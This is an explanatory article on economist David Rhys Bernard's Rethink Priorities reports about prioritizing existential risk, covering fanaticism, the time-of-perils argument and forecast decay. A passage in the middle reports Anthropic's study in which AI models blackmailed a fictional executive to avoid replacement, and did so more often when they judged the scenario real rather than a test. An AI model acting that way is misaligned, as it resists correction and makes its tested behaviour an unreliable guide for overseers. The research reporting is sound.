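# David Rhys Bernard's work at Rethink Priorities on existential risk and cause prioritization

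## Who Bernard is and what the 2023 project asked

David Rhys Bernard is an economist who studies how well anyone can estimate the long-run effects of a policy. In October 2023, while working at the research organization Rethink Priorities, he published two reports on whether reducing existential risk should come before every other cause. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The reports are part of the CURVE sequence ("Causes and Uncertainty: Rethinking Value in Expectation"). The main audience for the sequence is the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how money and effort can do the most good. Cause prioritization is the movement's term for deciding how to divide resources among problems such as malaria, factory farming and dangerous AI.

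### Career

Bernard studied philosophy, politics and economics at Warwick and then public policy and development in Paris, according to Fulbright, which gave him an award to continue his research at Berkeley. He defended his doctoral thesis, *Using experiments to evaluate non-experimental methods*, at the Paris School of Economics on 12 September 2023. Such work starts with a randomized trial, which assigns a treatment by chance so that researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to the treatment. They then answer the same question with a cheaper statistical method, and the gap between the two answers measures that method's error. One of his CURVE reports applies this procedure to predictions.

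During his doctorate, Bernard also worked part-time at Rethink Priorities. In a forum comment, he described working six days a week, two there and four on his thesis. He worked on reports about lead exposure and charter cities, which are new cities with their own rules. Advocates of charter cities often cited Shenzhen, the Chinese special economic zone that became a metropolis. Bernard thought relying on Shenzhen alone was cherry-picking, and that the record of special economic zones in general was a better guide to how the next project would do.

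He moved to the funder Open Philanthropy in January 2024, at first to look for promising new causes. The funder is now called Coefficient Giving and lists him as an associate program officer for capacity building in global catastrophic risks.

### The team and its two targets

Rethink Priorities launched the Worldview Investigations Team in January 2023 under Bob Fischer. The team takes philosophical questions that bear on where donors should give and turns them into narrower ones that researchers can address with a model or a body of evidence. It does commissioned work for funders and also pursues its own agenda. Its approach follows an earlier Rethink Priorities project, in which researchers asked which observable traits would count as evidence that an invertebrate can feel, then searched the scientific literature for each trait.

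Fischer and Hayley Clatterbuck opened the CURVE sequence with Rethink Priorities' *Causes and Uncertainty*, which questions the common beliefs that people should set priorities by maximizing expected value and that doing so puts existential risk ahead of everything else. A reader can reject either belief and keep the other, so the series aimed both to consider alternatives to maximizing expected value and to test whether it really does prioritize existential risk. The series does not recommend any particular split of money between causes.

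Expected value maximization means choosing the option with the highest probability-weighted average value, however unlikely success is. Suppose a donor can either save 100 lives for certain or fund a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion. The gamble has an expected value of 1,000 lives (a billion divided by a million), so a donor following the rule would choose it, although it will almost certainly save nobody. If the chance were one in a trillion, the expected value would fall to a thousandth of a life, but raising the number of lives at stake to a million billion would bring it back to 1,000.

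Fanaticism means letting tiny probabilities of enormous value decide what to do. Fischer and Clatterbuck illustrate it with Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger who claims magical powers asks for your wallet today and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. If the promised reward can grow without limit, anyone who gives the stranger's story any probability above zero seems bound to hand over the wallet.

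The team grants that strong arguments support the rule. When a forum reader asked whether the alternatives might have equally unappealing consequences, the team replied that it was mostly content to motivate them without defending them at length. The first aim is therefore exploratory, since the series shows what would change under another rule but gives much less reason to adopt one.

Three of the other reports map the ground around Bernard's:

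- The report on risk aversion found that the ranking of causes depends on what a donor is averse to, since dread of the worst outcomes favours work against catastrophe while dread of making no difference favours helping people who already exist.
- The report on contractualism, the view that morality concerns what we can justify to each person affected, found that it favours the surest global health spending over existential risk work even where the latter has the higher expected value.
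- Laura Duffy, counting only the next few generations, found that existential risk work competes with animal causes and is probably no more than ten times as cost-effective as global health work.

The lead of up to ten times in Duffy's result falls far short of the overwhelming priority that some advocates claim. To justify that claim, they have to count the far future, and both of Bernard's reports are about whether they can. In *Charting the precipice*, Bernard (2023) identifies 18 premises in the argument that safe AI would end a dangerous period and open a vast future. His other report, *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, appeared on the EA Forum on 25 October 2023 and measures how quickly predictions of an intervention's effects lose precision.

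### Persistence, cancellation and prediction

"Long-run effects are uncertain" can mean at least three things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Arvo Muñoz Morán, another member of the team, uses the word "persistence" for how long a reduction in risk lasts. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, he gives the example of a bill restricting AI computing power that a new government is likely to overturn after five years, whereas a shield in space against asteroids might work for thousands. In his model, each year humanity either goes extinct, and all later value is lost, or survives and adds that year's value to the total. An intervention cuts the annual risk by some fraction for a set number of years, and its worth is the difference between the expected totals with and without it.

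The table gives some of his results for an intervention that removes one ten-thousandth of each year's extinction risk. The unit is the value of one year of the world as it was in 2023. "Time of perils" means that risk is high now but later becomes low. "Cubic growth" means that the value of each year rises with the cube of time, as it might if humanity spread through space.

| Years the reduction lasts | Constant risk, constant value | Time of perils, constant value | Time of perils, cubic growth |
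|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0018 | 10,900 |
| 5 | 0.0005 | 0.0089 | 54,600 |
| 50 | 0.0047 | 0.088 | 546,000 |
| 500 | 0.030 | 0.21 | 1.29 million |
| 2,000 | 0.044 | 0.31 | 2.02 million |

Going from 5 years to 50 multiplies the value roughly tenfold in every column, while going from 500 to 2,000 adds only about 50%, because protection in a distant year has value only if humanity survives until then.

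Muñoz Morán thinks persistence is unlikely to exceed 50 years. He argues that politics and technology weaken most measures, and that given enough time somebody else would probably have done something similar. Actions that cut risk both drastically and for a long time are rare. He offers this as an empirical hypothesis, without a dataset of past interventions to support it, so the 50-year figure is best read as an informed guess.

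*How bad would human extinction be?*, Rethink Priorities' summary of his work, concludes that protection must last relatively long to have great value. The table only partly supports this, because the value depends far more on the assumptions about future risk and growth than on how long protection lasts. A single year of protection is worth 10,900 years of the present world if risk later falls and value grows cubically, while 2,000 years of protection is worth about two weeks if neither happens.

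*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health work yields about 10,000 quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year in full health. Work on existential risk slightly raises the chance that an intelligent civilization exists 1,000 years from now. After that date, what Tarsney calls an exogenous nullifying event can erase the difference the grant made. A catastrophe might destroy the civilization anyway, or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved or arrived, so that there would have been a civilization in either case. If such events occur at a rate of *r* per year, the chance that none has occurred after *t* years is e^(−*rt*), so the expected gain shrinks over time as if under a discount rate.

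Tarsney deliberately chooses inputs that disfavour the long-term option. He assumes that all human labour over the next thousand years could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, and calculates that $1 million buys about two trillionths of that labour. On these assumptions, the grant raises the chance of survival by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

If humanity stays on Earth and produces 6 billion quality-adjusted life years annually, the grant yields an expected 0.00012 of a life year per year. At that rate, it would take about 83 million years to match the 10,000 from public health, so the long-term option is better only if *r* is below about 0.000000012 per year. If humanity settles other stars, value grows much faster and the threshold rises to about 0.000135 per year, or one cancelling event every 7,400 years.

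These thresholds depend heavily on the inputs. If $1 million buys a one-in-ten-billion improvement and a future Earth holds a hundred times today's value, the Earth-bound threshold rises to 0.006 per year, which Tarsney finds entirely realistic. When he allows for uncertainty about *r* and about which model is right, the expected-value case for the long-term option becomes robust. On some plausible views of the world, though, that case depends on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs, which revives the worry about fanaticism.

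In his report for Rethink Priorities on uncertainty over time, Bernard asked how well anyone can predict the effect of an intervention. An intervention may do enormous good for centuries, but a donor choosing today has only an estimate of that good. Bernard wanted to know how quickly such estimates get worse as they reach further ahead, and how much weight a sensible person should give them. He used randomized trials from development economics, where he could check predictions against results up to 20 years later, and found that errors grew slowly.

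### One policy, three questions

Suppose AI is the only threat to humanity and carries a 0.2% risk of extinction each year. A government adopts a policy that halves this to 0.1% for 20 years. Then a successor repeals it and the risk goes back to 0.2%. (The numbers are invented, though the starting risk is close to one that Muñoz Morán uses.)

The policy lasts 20 years and raises humanity's chance of surviving that period from about 96.1% to about 98.0%. The benefit continues after repeal, and can last very long, because humanity is still there in the cases where it survived only because of the policy. So an argument that the reduction in risk would be short-lived doesn't necessarily show that its effect would be short-lived.

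Cancellation is the shrinking of the 1.9-point gain after repeal. With risk back at 0.2% a year, the chance of getting through the next thousand years without a catastrophe is only about 14%, and the gain shrinks to 0.26 points over that time. If every surviving year is worth the same, the policy adds about 10 expected years of human existence. If the risk instead fell to 0.01% a year once the policy ended, most of the gain would remain after a thousand years, and the same policy would add about 195 expected years. This is why so much of the argument for existential risk work depends on whether a safer period lies ahead.

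All of those calculations depend on the policy halving the risk. Bernard asks how the government could have known beforehand that it would. The policy might instead have cut the risk by a tenth, or raised it by driving development to less careful companies. Officials might forecast the effect in year 2 from evidence about who complies. For year 20 they would have to guess at technologies that don't exist yet, and for year 1,000 they would have very little to go on. Poor foresight weakens the case for choosing this policy over one whose benefits are easier to predict, though it doesn't change the policy's actual effect.

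An effect can be either persistent or predictable without being both. For example, everyone may correctly expect a bill to last only five years. Tarsney observes that a corrosion-resistant object buried deep underground will probably still be there in a million years. That effect is both persistent and predictable, but it doesn't matter to anyone.

He also warns that the worries overlap. One reason to expect our improvements to fade is that we can't tell which of them would last, so his cancellation rate may already include some of the ignorance that Bernard sets out to measure. Applying both discounts in full risks counting the same doubt twice.

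Bernard saw a mismatch between his model and the usual aim of existential risk work, which is to move the world from a dangerous state into a stable, safer one. He accepted that some readers would prefer a model like Tarsney's, in which an outside event can push the world out of that safer state again. He kept his own partly because it can represent the same benefit as a yearly stream of expected value, and partly because the parameters of a model like Tarsney's are much harder to estimate from data.

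## The argument that safe AI would end a time of perils

Whether a safer period lies ahead matters most to people who think the present is very dangerous. The philosopher David Thorstad showed that a high level of risk can weaken the case for reducing it, contrary to what they might expect. He made the argument first in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) and then in a journal version, *High risk, low reward*.

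Suppose every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected future is then worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is 4 centuries' worth at a 20% risk and 999 at 0.1%. A project that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, without changing the risk in later centuries, raises the chance of surviving this century by *f* × *r*. Surviving is worth *v*/*r*, which is the value of this century plus the expected future after it. The project is therefore worth (*f* × *r*) × (*v*/*r*) = *fv*, which doesn't depend on *r*. A 10% cut is worth a tenth of a century whether the risk is 20% or 0.2%.

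If the project instead removes a fixed number of percentage points of risk, pessimism lowers its value. Removing a tenth of a point is worth a hundred times as much when the risk is 0.2% as when it is 20%. If later centuries are more valuable, reducing risk is worth more at any risk level, but the increase is far larger when risk is low. If value rises with the cube of time, a 10% cut in risk is worth about 60 times the value of the present century at a 20% risk and about 75 million times at 0.2%.

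These calculations change if risk later falls. The table, from *High risk, low reward*, shows the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk, measured in centuries of the world at its present value. It assumes that risk is 20% per century until it eventually drops for good.

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
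| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

The argument works only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% chance of dying each day for a weekend with someone who faces it for a year. The first should devote a lot to surviving, while the second will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left. Accepting a short time of perils largely removes the conflict with pessimism. With two dangerous centuries, the value of cutting risk by a given proportion rises with the risk until the risk reaches about 50%.

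Thorstad then looked for reasons to expect such a fall. Humanity might grow wiser, but he found no account of how wisdom would reduce the risk by enough. Leopold Aschenbrenner's growth model predicts that richer societies will spend more on safety, but it treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas pessimists mostly fear technology. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but in *The Precipice*, the standard work on existential risk, Toby Ord estimates the risk from all natural causes this century at 1 in 10,000 and the total risk at 1 in 6. In 2022 Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false". He set AI aside as too large a question for one paper.

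### Four claims and 18 premises

Bernard examined the argument that safe AI would end the time of perils, which Thorstad had left out. When Michael Plant, a forum reader, asked how the two projects differed, Bernard said he chose AI mainly because scholars of existential risk seemed to find that version of the argument the most compelling.

Bernard describes a view about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. On this view, if such AI is aligned with humanity's aims, it will also deal with the other threats and open up a vast future. Bernard thinks four claims would together make existential risk work overwhelmingly valuable, and he breaks them into 18 premises.

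| Claim | Premises |
|---|---|
| Existential risk is high now, and people can reduce it | 1. Advanced AI that plans and acts becomes possible and affordable. 2. Incentives to deploy it are strong. 3. Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI. 4. Some misaligned AI is deployed and seeks power. 5. Some of it permanently disempowers humanity. 6. Other risks are substantial, but don't guarantee extinction before aligned AI arrives. |
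| Aligned transformative AI will bring the risk very low and keep it there | 7. Aligned AI can solve the other existential risks. 8. It also eliminates the risk from misaligned AI. 9. It stays aligned indefinitely. 10. No bad actor ever controls AI that follows its developers' intentions. 11. There are no unknown unknowns. |
| The result will be a very long, large and good future | 12. Aligned AI produces a great deal of value. 13. Human or human-descended lives are good. 14. Animal lives are not too bad. 15. Digital minds matter, and their lives are not too bad. 16. Humanity meets no aliens. |
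| Morality makes acting for this future overwhelmingly worthwhile | 17. Value adds up across lives. 18. Future lives count for nearly as much as present ones. |

The second half of the first claim is that people can reduce the risk, and none of the first six premises covers it. Someone could accept all 18 premises and still doubt that any particular grant would help. Bernard also leaves expected value maximization off the list, though he notes that the step from "most valuable" to "what we should do" requires a rule of that kind.

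### How dangerous AI is now

The first five premises come from Joe Carlsmith's report *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*. Carlsmith is concerned with systems that can make and carry out plans and understand their strategic situation, even if they aren't all-knowing. Power is useful for almost any goal, so a system whose aims are somewhat wrong could have reason to acquire it and to resist correction. Carlsmith estimated probabilities up to 2070, but Bernard points out that the dangerous period could last longer.

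He has doubts about each step. Governments might restrict the systems or keep them for themselves, as they did with nuclear weapons, though cheap computing power would make that harder. In 2020, the researcher John Wentworth put the chance of alignment coming about by default at 10%. A deployed system might also be only slightly misaligned and cause a disaster from which humanity recovers, leaving the long future intact. In a large forecasting tournament, superforecasters and specialists rated extinction from AI 10 to 100 times less likely than a catastrophe from AI.

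Premise 6 is stronger than the argument requires. Another reader, Michael St Jules, pointed out that the other risks could be negligible as long as the risk from AI was not. Bernard agreed and said he had been describing a common view.

In 2023 Bernard wrote that public AI models showed little evidence of seeking power. More evidence is now available. For *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), the AI company Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers harmless business goals and access to email at fictional companies. In one test, a model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, as did Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Instructions not to do such things made blackmail less common but did not end it. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, and Anthropic knew of no such case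 in real use.

This bears mainly on premises 3 and 4. Some models acknowledged in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and did it anyway, which suggests that teaching a system what people value isn't enough to make it act accordingly. Blackmailing one fictional person to avoid being replaced still falls far short of gathering power over humanity. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail far more often when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was being tested, so good behaviour in tests may be a poor guide to behaviour in real use.

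On premise 1, the evaluation group METR reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) that the length of software tasks AI models can complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching about an hour. METR measured length by how long a task takes a skilled person. Systems that plan and act over long periods now look much less hypothetical than they did when Bernard wrote.

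Neither finding settles whether such a system could permanently disempower humanity (premise 5) or tests the premises about what happens after aligned AI arrives. If anything, evidence that alignment fails easily supports one of the first two claims but weakens the other, because it makes the present look more dangerous and makes it harder to believe that a system will stay aligned forever.

### Whether aligned AI would keep the world safe

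Plant asked Bernard which premises were least plausible. Bernard replied that he wasn't an expert and had mostly collected premises that seemed common. He said his own probabilities felt most fragile for the second claim, that future risk would fall, and especially for whether AI could nearly eliminate the other dangers and remain aligned.

Premise 7 requires AI to reduce existential risk to a very low level. In Thorstad's table, if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, the same project is about a hundred times less valuable when later risk is 1% per century than when it is 0.01%. For engineered diseases, Bernard considers the possibility that defence will turn out to be easier than attack, which nobody can establish yet. Otherwise, AI would have to stop anyone from using such weapons, which might take more surveillance than people would accept. AI might predict a supervolcanic eruption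 without being able to prevent it. Wars between great powers could be even harder to prevent, particularly if AI speeds up arms races. Developers may also have to give up some capability to keep a system aligned, which could leave it too weak to reduce these risks enough.

Even a successful aligned system has to deal with misaligned ones built later. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that a dominant aligned AI would probably withstand them. Bernard regards this as speculative and asks how capable the dominant system would have to be and what freedoms people would have to give up for its protection.

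Premise 9 requires this arrangement to last. The system and its successors must resist outsiders' attempts to corrupt them, and their aims must not drift. If alignment had even a 1% chance per century of failing and ending humanity, the later risk could never fall below the level in the top row of Thorstad's table.

"Aligned" can also mean aligned with the developer, in which case the outcome depends on who the developer is. Terrorists could use an obedient system to do harm, and a government or company could use it to take a larger share of the world's wealth. Bernard adds that the people in charge might have no wish to expand beyond Earth. On the view he is examining, that could also be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would miss most of its potential. Vasco Grilo, another commenter, wanted AI to follow impartial values rather than human ones, and would accept human extinction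 if that maximized total wellbeing. An AI aligned in his sense might therefore cause human extinction, which the argument expects aligned AI to prevent.

Bernard thought "no unknown unknowns" was the least plausible premise, though he found it hard to say what followed from that. New threats may keep appearing if technology can advance without limit, and even if it can't, some dangerous inventions may still be undiscovered. The premise is almost certainly false if read literally, since there will surely be some danger that nobody has thought of. But the argument would still work with a weaker premise, that AI will notice new dangers in time to deal with them.

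### A good future, and for whom

Even if humanity survives, its future could be small or unpleasant. An AI that answered to a broad coalition might prevent extinction, because nearly everyone wants that, but never settle space, because people disagree about whether to do it. Falling birth rates could shrink the population. People's preference for "natural" food could keep animal farming going. Digital minds could add enormous value if they live well, but if they have no rights, their owners will have an economic reason to exploit them.

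St Jules suggested that work on AI alignment might also help prevent very bad futures, although he wasn't sure that it does so on balance. Bernard replied that he had been surprised at how little people distinguished between an empty universe and one full of suffering. The term "existential catastrophe" covers both. If beings can suffer much more intensely than they can enjoy life, the worst futures are worse than the best futures are good. In that case, keeping humanity alive and steering it away from terrible outcomes are different goals, and a donor can't assume that one project serves both.

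The two also discussed aliens. St Jules listed ways in which humans and aliens might help, harm or limit each other. Bernard saw that, for someone who adds up all wellbeing, human extinction would be a much smaller loss if aliens with similar values would settle the same regions of space in humanity's absence. He admitted he found it uncomfortable that his priorities should depend on something so abstract and unknowable.

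Bernard presents person-affecting views as rivals to premise 17. On these views, morality is about making people better off rather than adding new people. St Jules replied that they may not lower the stakes, which could be enormous even without premise 17. Some versions still count it as better for happier people to exist in place of less happy ones. Even on a version that counts only people alive today, medicine or mind uploading might give those people extraordinarily long lives. He added that such a view might favour building AI faster, and that most people care much less about their own distant future than about the next few years.

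Premise 18 also allows more disagreement than it might seem to, since someone who counts every future life at 1% of a present one can still value a vast future enormously. But with a discount that compounds at 1% a year, a life in a thousand years counts for about 1/23,000 of a life today.

### Multiplying the premises

In a footnote, Bernard supposes that all 18 premises are necessary, equally likely and independent. If each has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all hold is 0.5¹⁸, or 0.00038%. At 75% each, it is 0.56%. For 25%, he gives 0.00000015%, which is about 100 times too high; the correct figure is 0.0000000015%. The mistake doesn't affect his argument, since both numbers are negligible.

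The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each of the 18 premises has a 90% probability, the whole argument has a probability of 15%. Bernard told Plant that the argument needs only the four broad claims, and at 50% each those give 6.25%. To reach 1%, someone would have to give each of the 18 premises about 77%, or each of the four claims about 32%. A person can feel equally unsure of the argument in both cases and get very different answers depending on how many parts they divide it into.

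Bernard warns that his calculation is open to the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone splits a claim into many steps, gives each a middling probability and treats the tiny product as a finding. One mistake is to judge each step on its own instead of assuming that the earlier steps have already happened. If the five premises about the fall in risk were independent and each had a 50% chance, the chance that all of them hold would be 3%. But Bernard notes that an AI that can solve every other existential risk is probably also good at stopping misaligned AI. If the first premise has a 50% chance and each of the others has a 90% chance given those before it, the chance that all five hold is 33%.

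The other common error is to overlook alternative ways the dangerous period might end, such as space settlement or a non-AI technology. Bernard says these possibilities would add to the probability of a safe future. Some premises aren't needed, such as the one about digital minds, which matters only for the largest futures. Bernard calls the 18 premises "placeholders" that are "not set in stone", says they don't form a logical argument, and declines to defend a probability for any of them.

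His conclusion that this version of the story deserves "low credence" is reasonable if it means that the story is more likely false than true. A conjunction can't be more probable than its weakest part, and several parts here are weak. But he also claims in his summary that relying on this version alone would mean acting on probabilities below 1%, and the report doesn't establish that figure. The illustrative calculation in a footnote gives a result that low if each premise has a probability of 75% or less, but Bernard himself says that those numbers should mean little to the reader.

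### Whether a low probability defeats the case

The size of the probability matters because even a small chance of a huge benefit can dominate an expected value. Thorstad's 10% cut in risk is worth 160 centuries if risk falls to 0.01% after two dangerous centuries, and a tenth of a century if risk never falls. Someone who gives that fall a 1% chance should value the cut at about 1.7 centuries, 17 times as much as someone who rules it out. A 0.00038% chance adds less than a thousandth of a century. If the future were much larger, even that chance would matter, which raises the worry about fanaticism.

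Richard Yetter Chappell made the general point in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025) that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation. Acting on a 1% probability is not fanatical either, and people buy insurance against less likely events. But the chance that a particular donor makes the difference is much smaller. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. If the chance that a long, safe future would follow is only 1%, the combined probability could be as low as 1 in 10 million.

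In his December 2025 essay *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad objected to taking the 1% for granted. In the versions of the time of perils that yield enormous values, the risk is 10–20% this century, falls by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and then stays low without exception for perhaps a million or a billion years. This is one of countless detailed stories about the far future, and most of them must have tiny probabilities because they can't all be true. His example of another is a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future has to listen to Christmas carols forever. He thinks it isn't obvious that the time of perils deserves a probability anywhere close to 1%, or even 10⁻¹⁵, until somebody argues for it.

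The comparison with carols is weak because, as David Mathers wrote in the comments on the Reflective Altruism essay, people generally don't want humans to die out and may work to prevent it, but hardly anyone wants endless carols. A commenter on the forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* had argued earlier that a return to low risk isn't especially surprising, since humanity's long survival suggests that risk was low for most of its history. On this view, the surprising claim is that risk is high now, which pessimists already believe. Another commenter answered that risk might also keep rising or swing up and down, and that only a short dangerous period followed by lasting safety would support the argument.

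Risk may not have to fall as steeply as in Thorstad's strong version, though. A commenter on *Rule high stakes in, not out* withdrew an objection after realizing that the future stays enormous in expectation if the risk in the *N*th century shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*. With a 20% risk in the first century, that means 2% in the tenth and 0.2% in the hundredth. Humanity would then have about a 22% chance of lasting a thousand centuries, compared with practically none if the risk stayed at 20%. Risk would still have to keep falling, but no single invention would have to end the danger all at once.

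Estimates of the chance of lasting safety vary widely. Carl Shulman, quoted in the Rethink Priorities report, thinks civilization is more than 50% likely to reach a robustly safe state. In 2023, the forum user JWS asked whether the team would put even rough numbers on the premises. Fischer replied that it had not committed to doing so but would gladly continue if funding became available.

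## How much weight predictions of the far future deserve

Even someone convinced that a safer age is coming must decide how much to trust a forecast that a particular project will help. In Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, Bernard extrapolated the slow growth in forecast errors he had found over 20 years to thousands of years, to see how much a reasonable person should still rely on such forecasts.

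### Predicting a long-run result from early data

His forecasts come from the surrogate index, a statistical method that predicts a long-run outcome from several short-run ones. Athey, Chetty and colleagues proposed the method in 2019 and give the current account of it in *The Surrogate Index* (2025).

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, explain it with a trial that gives cash to the parents of eight-year-olds. The researchers want to know whether the money makes the children more likely to finish high school at 18, but they have data only up to age 10. They proceed in three stages:

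1. They find a separate group of children for whom they know enrolment, test scores and height at 10 as well as graduation at 18. From this group they estimate an equation: graduation = *a* + *b*₁ × enrolment + *b*₂ × test score + *b*₃ × height.
2. They put the age-10 data of the children in the trial into the equation, which gives each child a predicted chance of graduating.
3. They compare the average prediction for children whose parents received cash with the average for the others. The difference is the forecast of the long-run effect.

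The method requires a fair comparison between the two groups of children in the trial, which random assignment provides. The equation must also hold equally well in both groups. The most demanding assumption is that the early outcomes capture every way the cash affects graduation. If the money also improved social skills that nobody measured, the forecast would miss that part of the effect.

Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results from Riverside and predicted them using data from three other places. With six quarters of early data, their prediction came close to the programme's actual effect over nine years.

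Bernard and colleagues ran a broader test. They removed the long-run results from nine development trials, predicted them with the surrogate index and compared the predictions with the actual results. The predictions were too low by about 0.05 standard deviations on average, whichever version of the method they used. They divided each effect by the standard deviation of the outcome in the control group so that they could compare effects on dollars with effects on kilograms. They suspect that the early data missed some routes to the long-run effect and that the prediction equations contained errors.

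### How fast the errors grew

Bernard used eight of the nine trials for his Rethink Priorities report, leaving out the trial of an empowerment programme in Bangladesh. The eight cover cash transfers and grants in several countries, HIV education and deworming in Kenya, psychotherapy in Pakistan, and an anti-poverty programme in India. A forecast's horizon is the time between the last early outcome it uses and the result it predicts. Seven of the eight trials ran for 12 years or less, so every forecast with a horizon over 12 years comes from the deworming trial, which ran for 20.

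Forecasts can be wrong because of bias, a consistent tendency to guess too high or too low, or noise, which scatters guesses in both directions. The average squared error equals the bias squared plus the variance of the errors. Bernard estimated the bias at −0.047 standard deviations and added 0.047 to every forecast to remove it, so he could treat the remaining squared error as noise.

Comparing the accuracy of short-term and long-term forecasts can mislead if people ask easier questions about the distant future. Javier Prieto, who studied predictions by grant investigators at Open Philanthropy, raised this as a possible reason why the predictions' accuracy varied little with their time horizon. Bernard addressed this with question fixed effects, which means he compared forecasts only with other forecasts of the same result. For example, he could predict deworming's effect on income at year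 10 using data up to year 2 or up to year 6. The question is equally hard in both cases, so any difference in accuracy should come from the time horizon.

Noise rose by 0.0009 a year with fixed effects (95% confidence interval −0.0013 to 0.0031) and by 0.0026 without them (−0.0006 to 0.0058). At the lower rate, noise would reach 0.09 after a century, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.3 standard deviations.

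Neither slope differs significantly from zero. The data are compatible with noise that doesn't grow over 20 years and with noise that grows three times as fast as Bernard's preferred estimate. Bernard sensibly assumes that the noise does grow, since it would be strange if distant effects were as easy to predict as near ones, but the size of the slope remains very uncertain.

### From noise to weight

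Bernard used a model by the economist Duncan Webb to work out how much weight a noisy prediction deserves. In the model, an estimate of an intervention's benefit in year *t* is a signal, equal to the true benefit plus noise. A person starts with a prior, which is a belief about how large such benefits tend to be, and combines it with the signal to form an updated belief, the posterior. If a back-of-the-envelope calculation and a careful trial both estimate a benefit of 100, the trial should change the person's belief more because it is less noisy.

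Webb's model assumes that the prior and the noise both follow normal distributions, the familiar bell curve. The share of the posterior estimate that comes from the signal is then:

weight on the signal = prior variance / (prior variance + noise)

Bernard set the average of the prior at zero, so that a randomly chosen intervention is as likely to do harm as good. The posterior estimate is then the signal multiplied by the weight. He took the prior variance, 0.054, from the spread of true long-run effects in the trials, and made what he called the "heroic assumption" that noise keeps rising by 0.0009 a year forever.

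Dividing through by 0.0009 simplifies the formula to roughly 60/(60 + *t*). The weight is 75% after 20 years, 50% after 60 and about 6% after 1,000. It is 50% at 60 years because the typical forecast error then equals the typical spread of true effects, about 0.23 standard deviations.

The first row of the table gives Bernard's published figures, which use the unrounded slope. The other rows show how much these figures depend on the assumed growth of noise.

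| How noise grows | Years until the weight is 10% | Years until it is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Steadily, by 0.0009 a year (preferred) | 561 | 6,168 |
| Steadily, by 0.0031 a year | 158 | 1,735 |
| Steadily, by 0.0026 a year | 187 | 2,047 |
| Steadily, by 0.0058 a year | 84 | 923 |
| Faster and faster | 68 | 337 |
| More and more slowly | 13,276 | 484,318 |

In the last two rows, noise rises with *t* to the power of 3/2 or 2/3 instead of with *t* itself. Bernard chose those powers for illustration because he had too little data to estimate the curve's shape.

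The introduction to the Rethink Priorities report still gave 1,600 and 18,000 years in August 2026, whereas the summary and the results table give 561 and 6,168. A slope of about 0.0003 would produce the higher figures, so they are probably left over from an earlier draft.

Bernard calls his preferred estimate a best case, which is too strong. He left out the lower ends of the confidence intervals because they are negative, and noise can't be negative. But the intervals also contain small positive slopes. If noise rose by 0.0001 a year, the weight would take nearly 5,000 years to fall to 10%.

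The formula also assumes that a forecast across a gap of zero years has no error. This is doubtful, because the errors in Bernard's data had a standard deviation of 0.133, or a variance of about 0.018, and the slope explains little of that over a few years. If the formula included that much noise from the start, the weight would begin at 75% instead of 100%. The difference would matter little later, since the weight would reach 10% after about 520 years, compared with 540 under the rounded formula.

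### Adding up the years

Bernard gives weights only for single years, so the sums that follow are not his, though they use his formula with the rounded slope.

Suppose an intervention appears to produce the same benefit every year for *T* years. After weighting, the total equals 60 × ln(1 + *T*/60) years of full benefit. A thousand years count as about 172, and a million years count as about 583. The total grows without limit, but once *T* is large, each tenfold increase in *T* adds only about 138 years.

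| Benefit appears to last | Noise grows more and more slowly | Noise grows steadily | Noise grows faster and faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 83 | 59 | 25 |
| 1,000 years | 529 | 172 | 33 |
| 1 million years | 15,900 | 583 | 37 |

In the right-hand column, even a benefit that lasted forever would count as only about 37 years. Twenty years of data can't show which column is right.

Discounting predictions of the far future greatly reduces how much the time of perils hypothesis matters. Without a discount, the hypothetical policy that halves extinction risk for 20 years adds about 10 expected years of human existence if the annual risk then returns to 0.2%, and about 195 if it falls to 0.01%. With Bernard's preferred weights, these figures become about 2 and 5, so a safe future makes the policy about two and a half times as valuable, instead of about twenty times.

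The result is very different if the benefit grows with the cube of time. The benefit in year 1,000 is then a thousand times the benefit in year 100, and it still counts about 150 times as much after applying the lower weight for year 1,000. The weighted benefit keeps rising even if the noise grows faster and faster. Someone who expects humanity to spread through space can therefore accept Bernard's discount and still conclude that most of the value lies in the far future.

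Bernard's model gives an estimate of an astronomical benefit the same weight as an estimate of a modest one for the same year. A large enough estimated benefit can therefore always make up for a low weight, so the model gives no protection against fanaticism.

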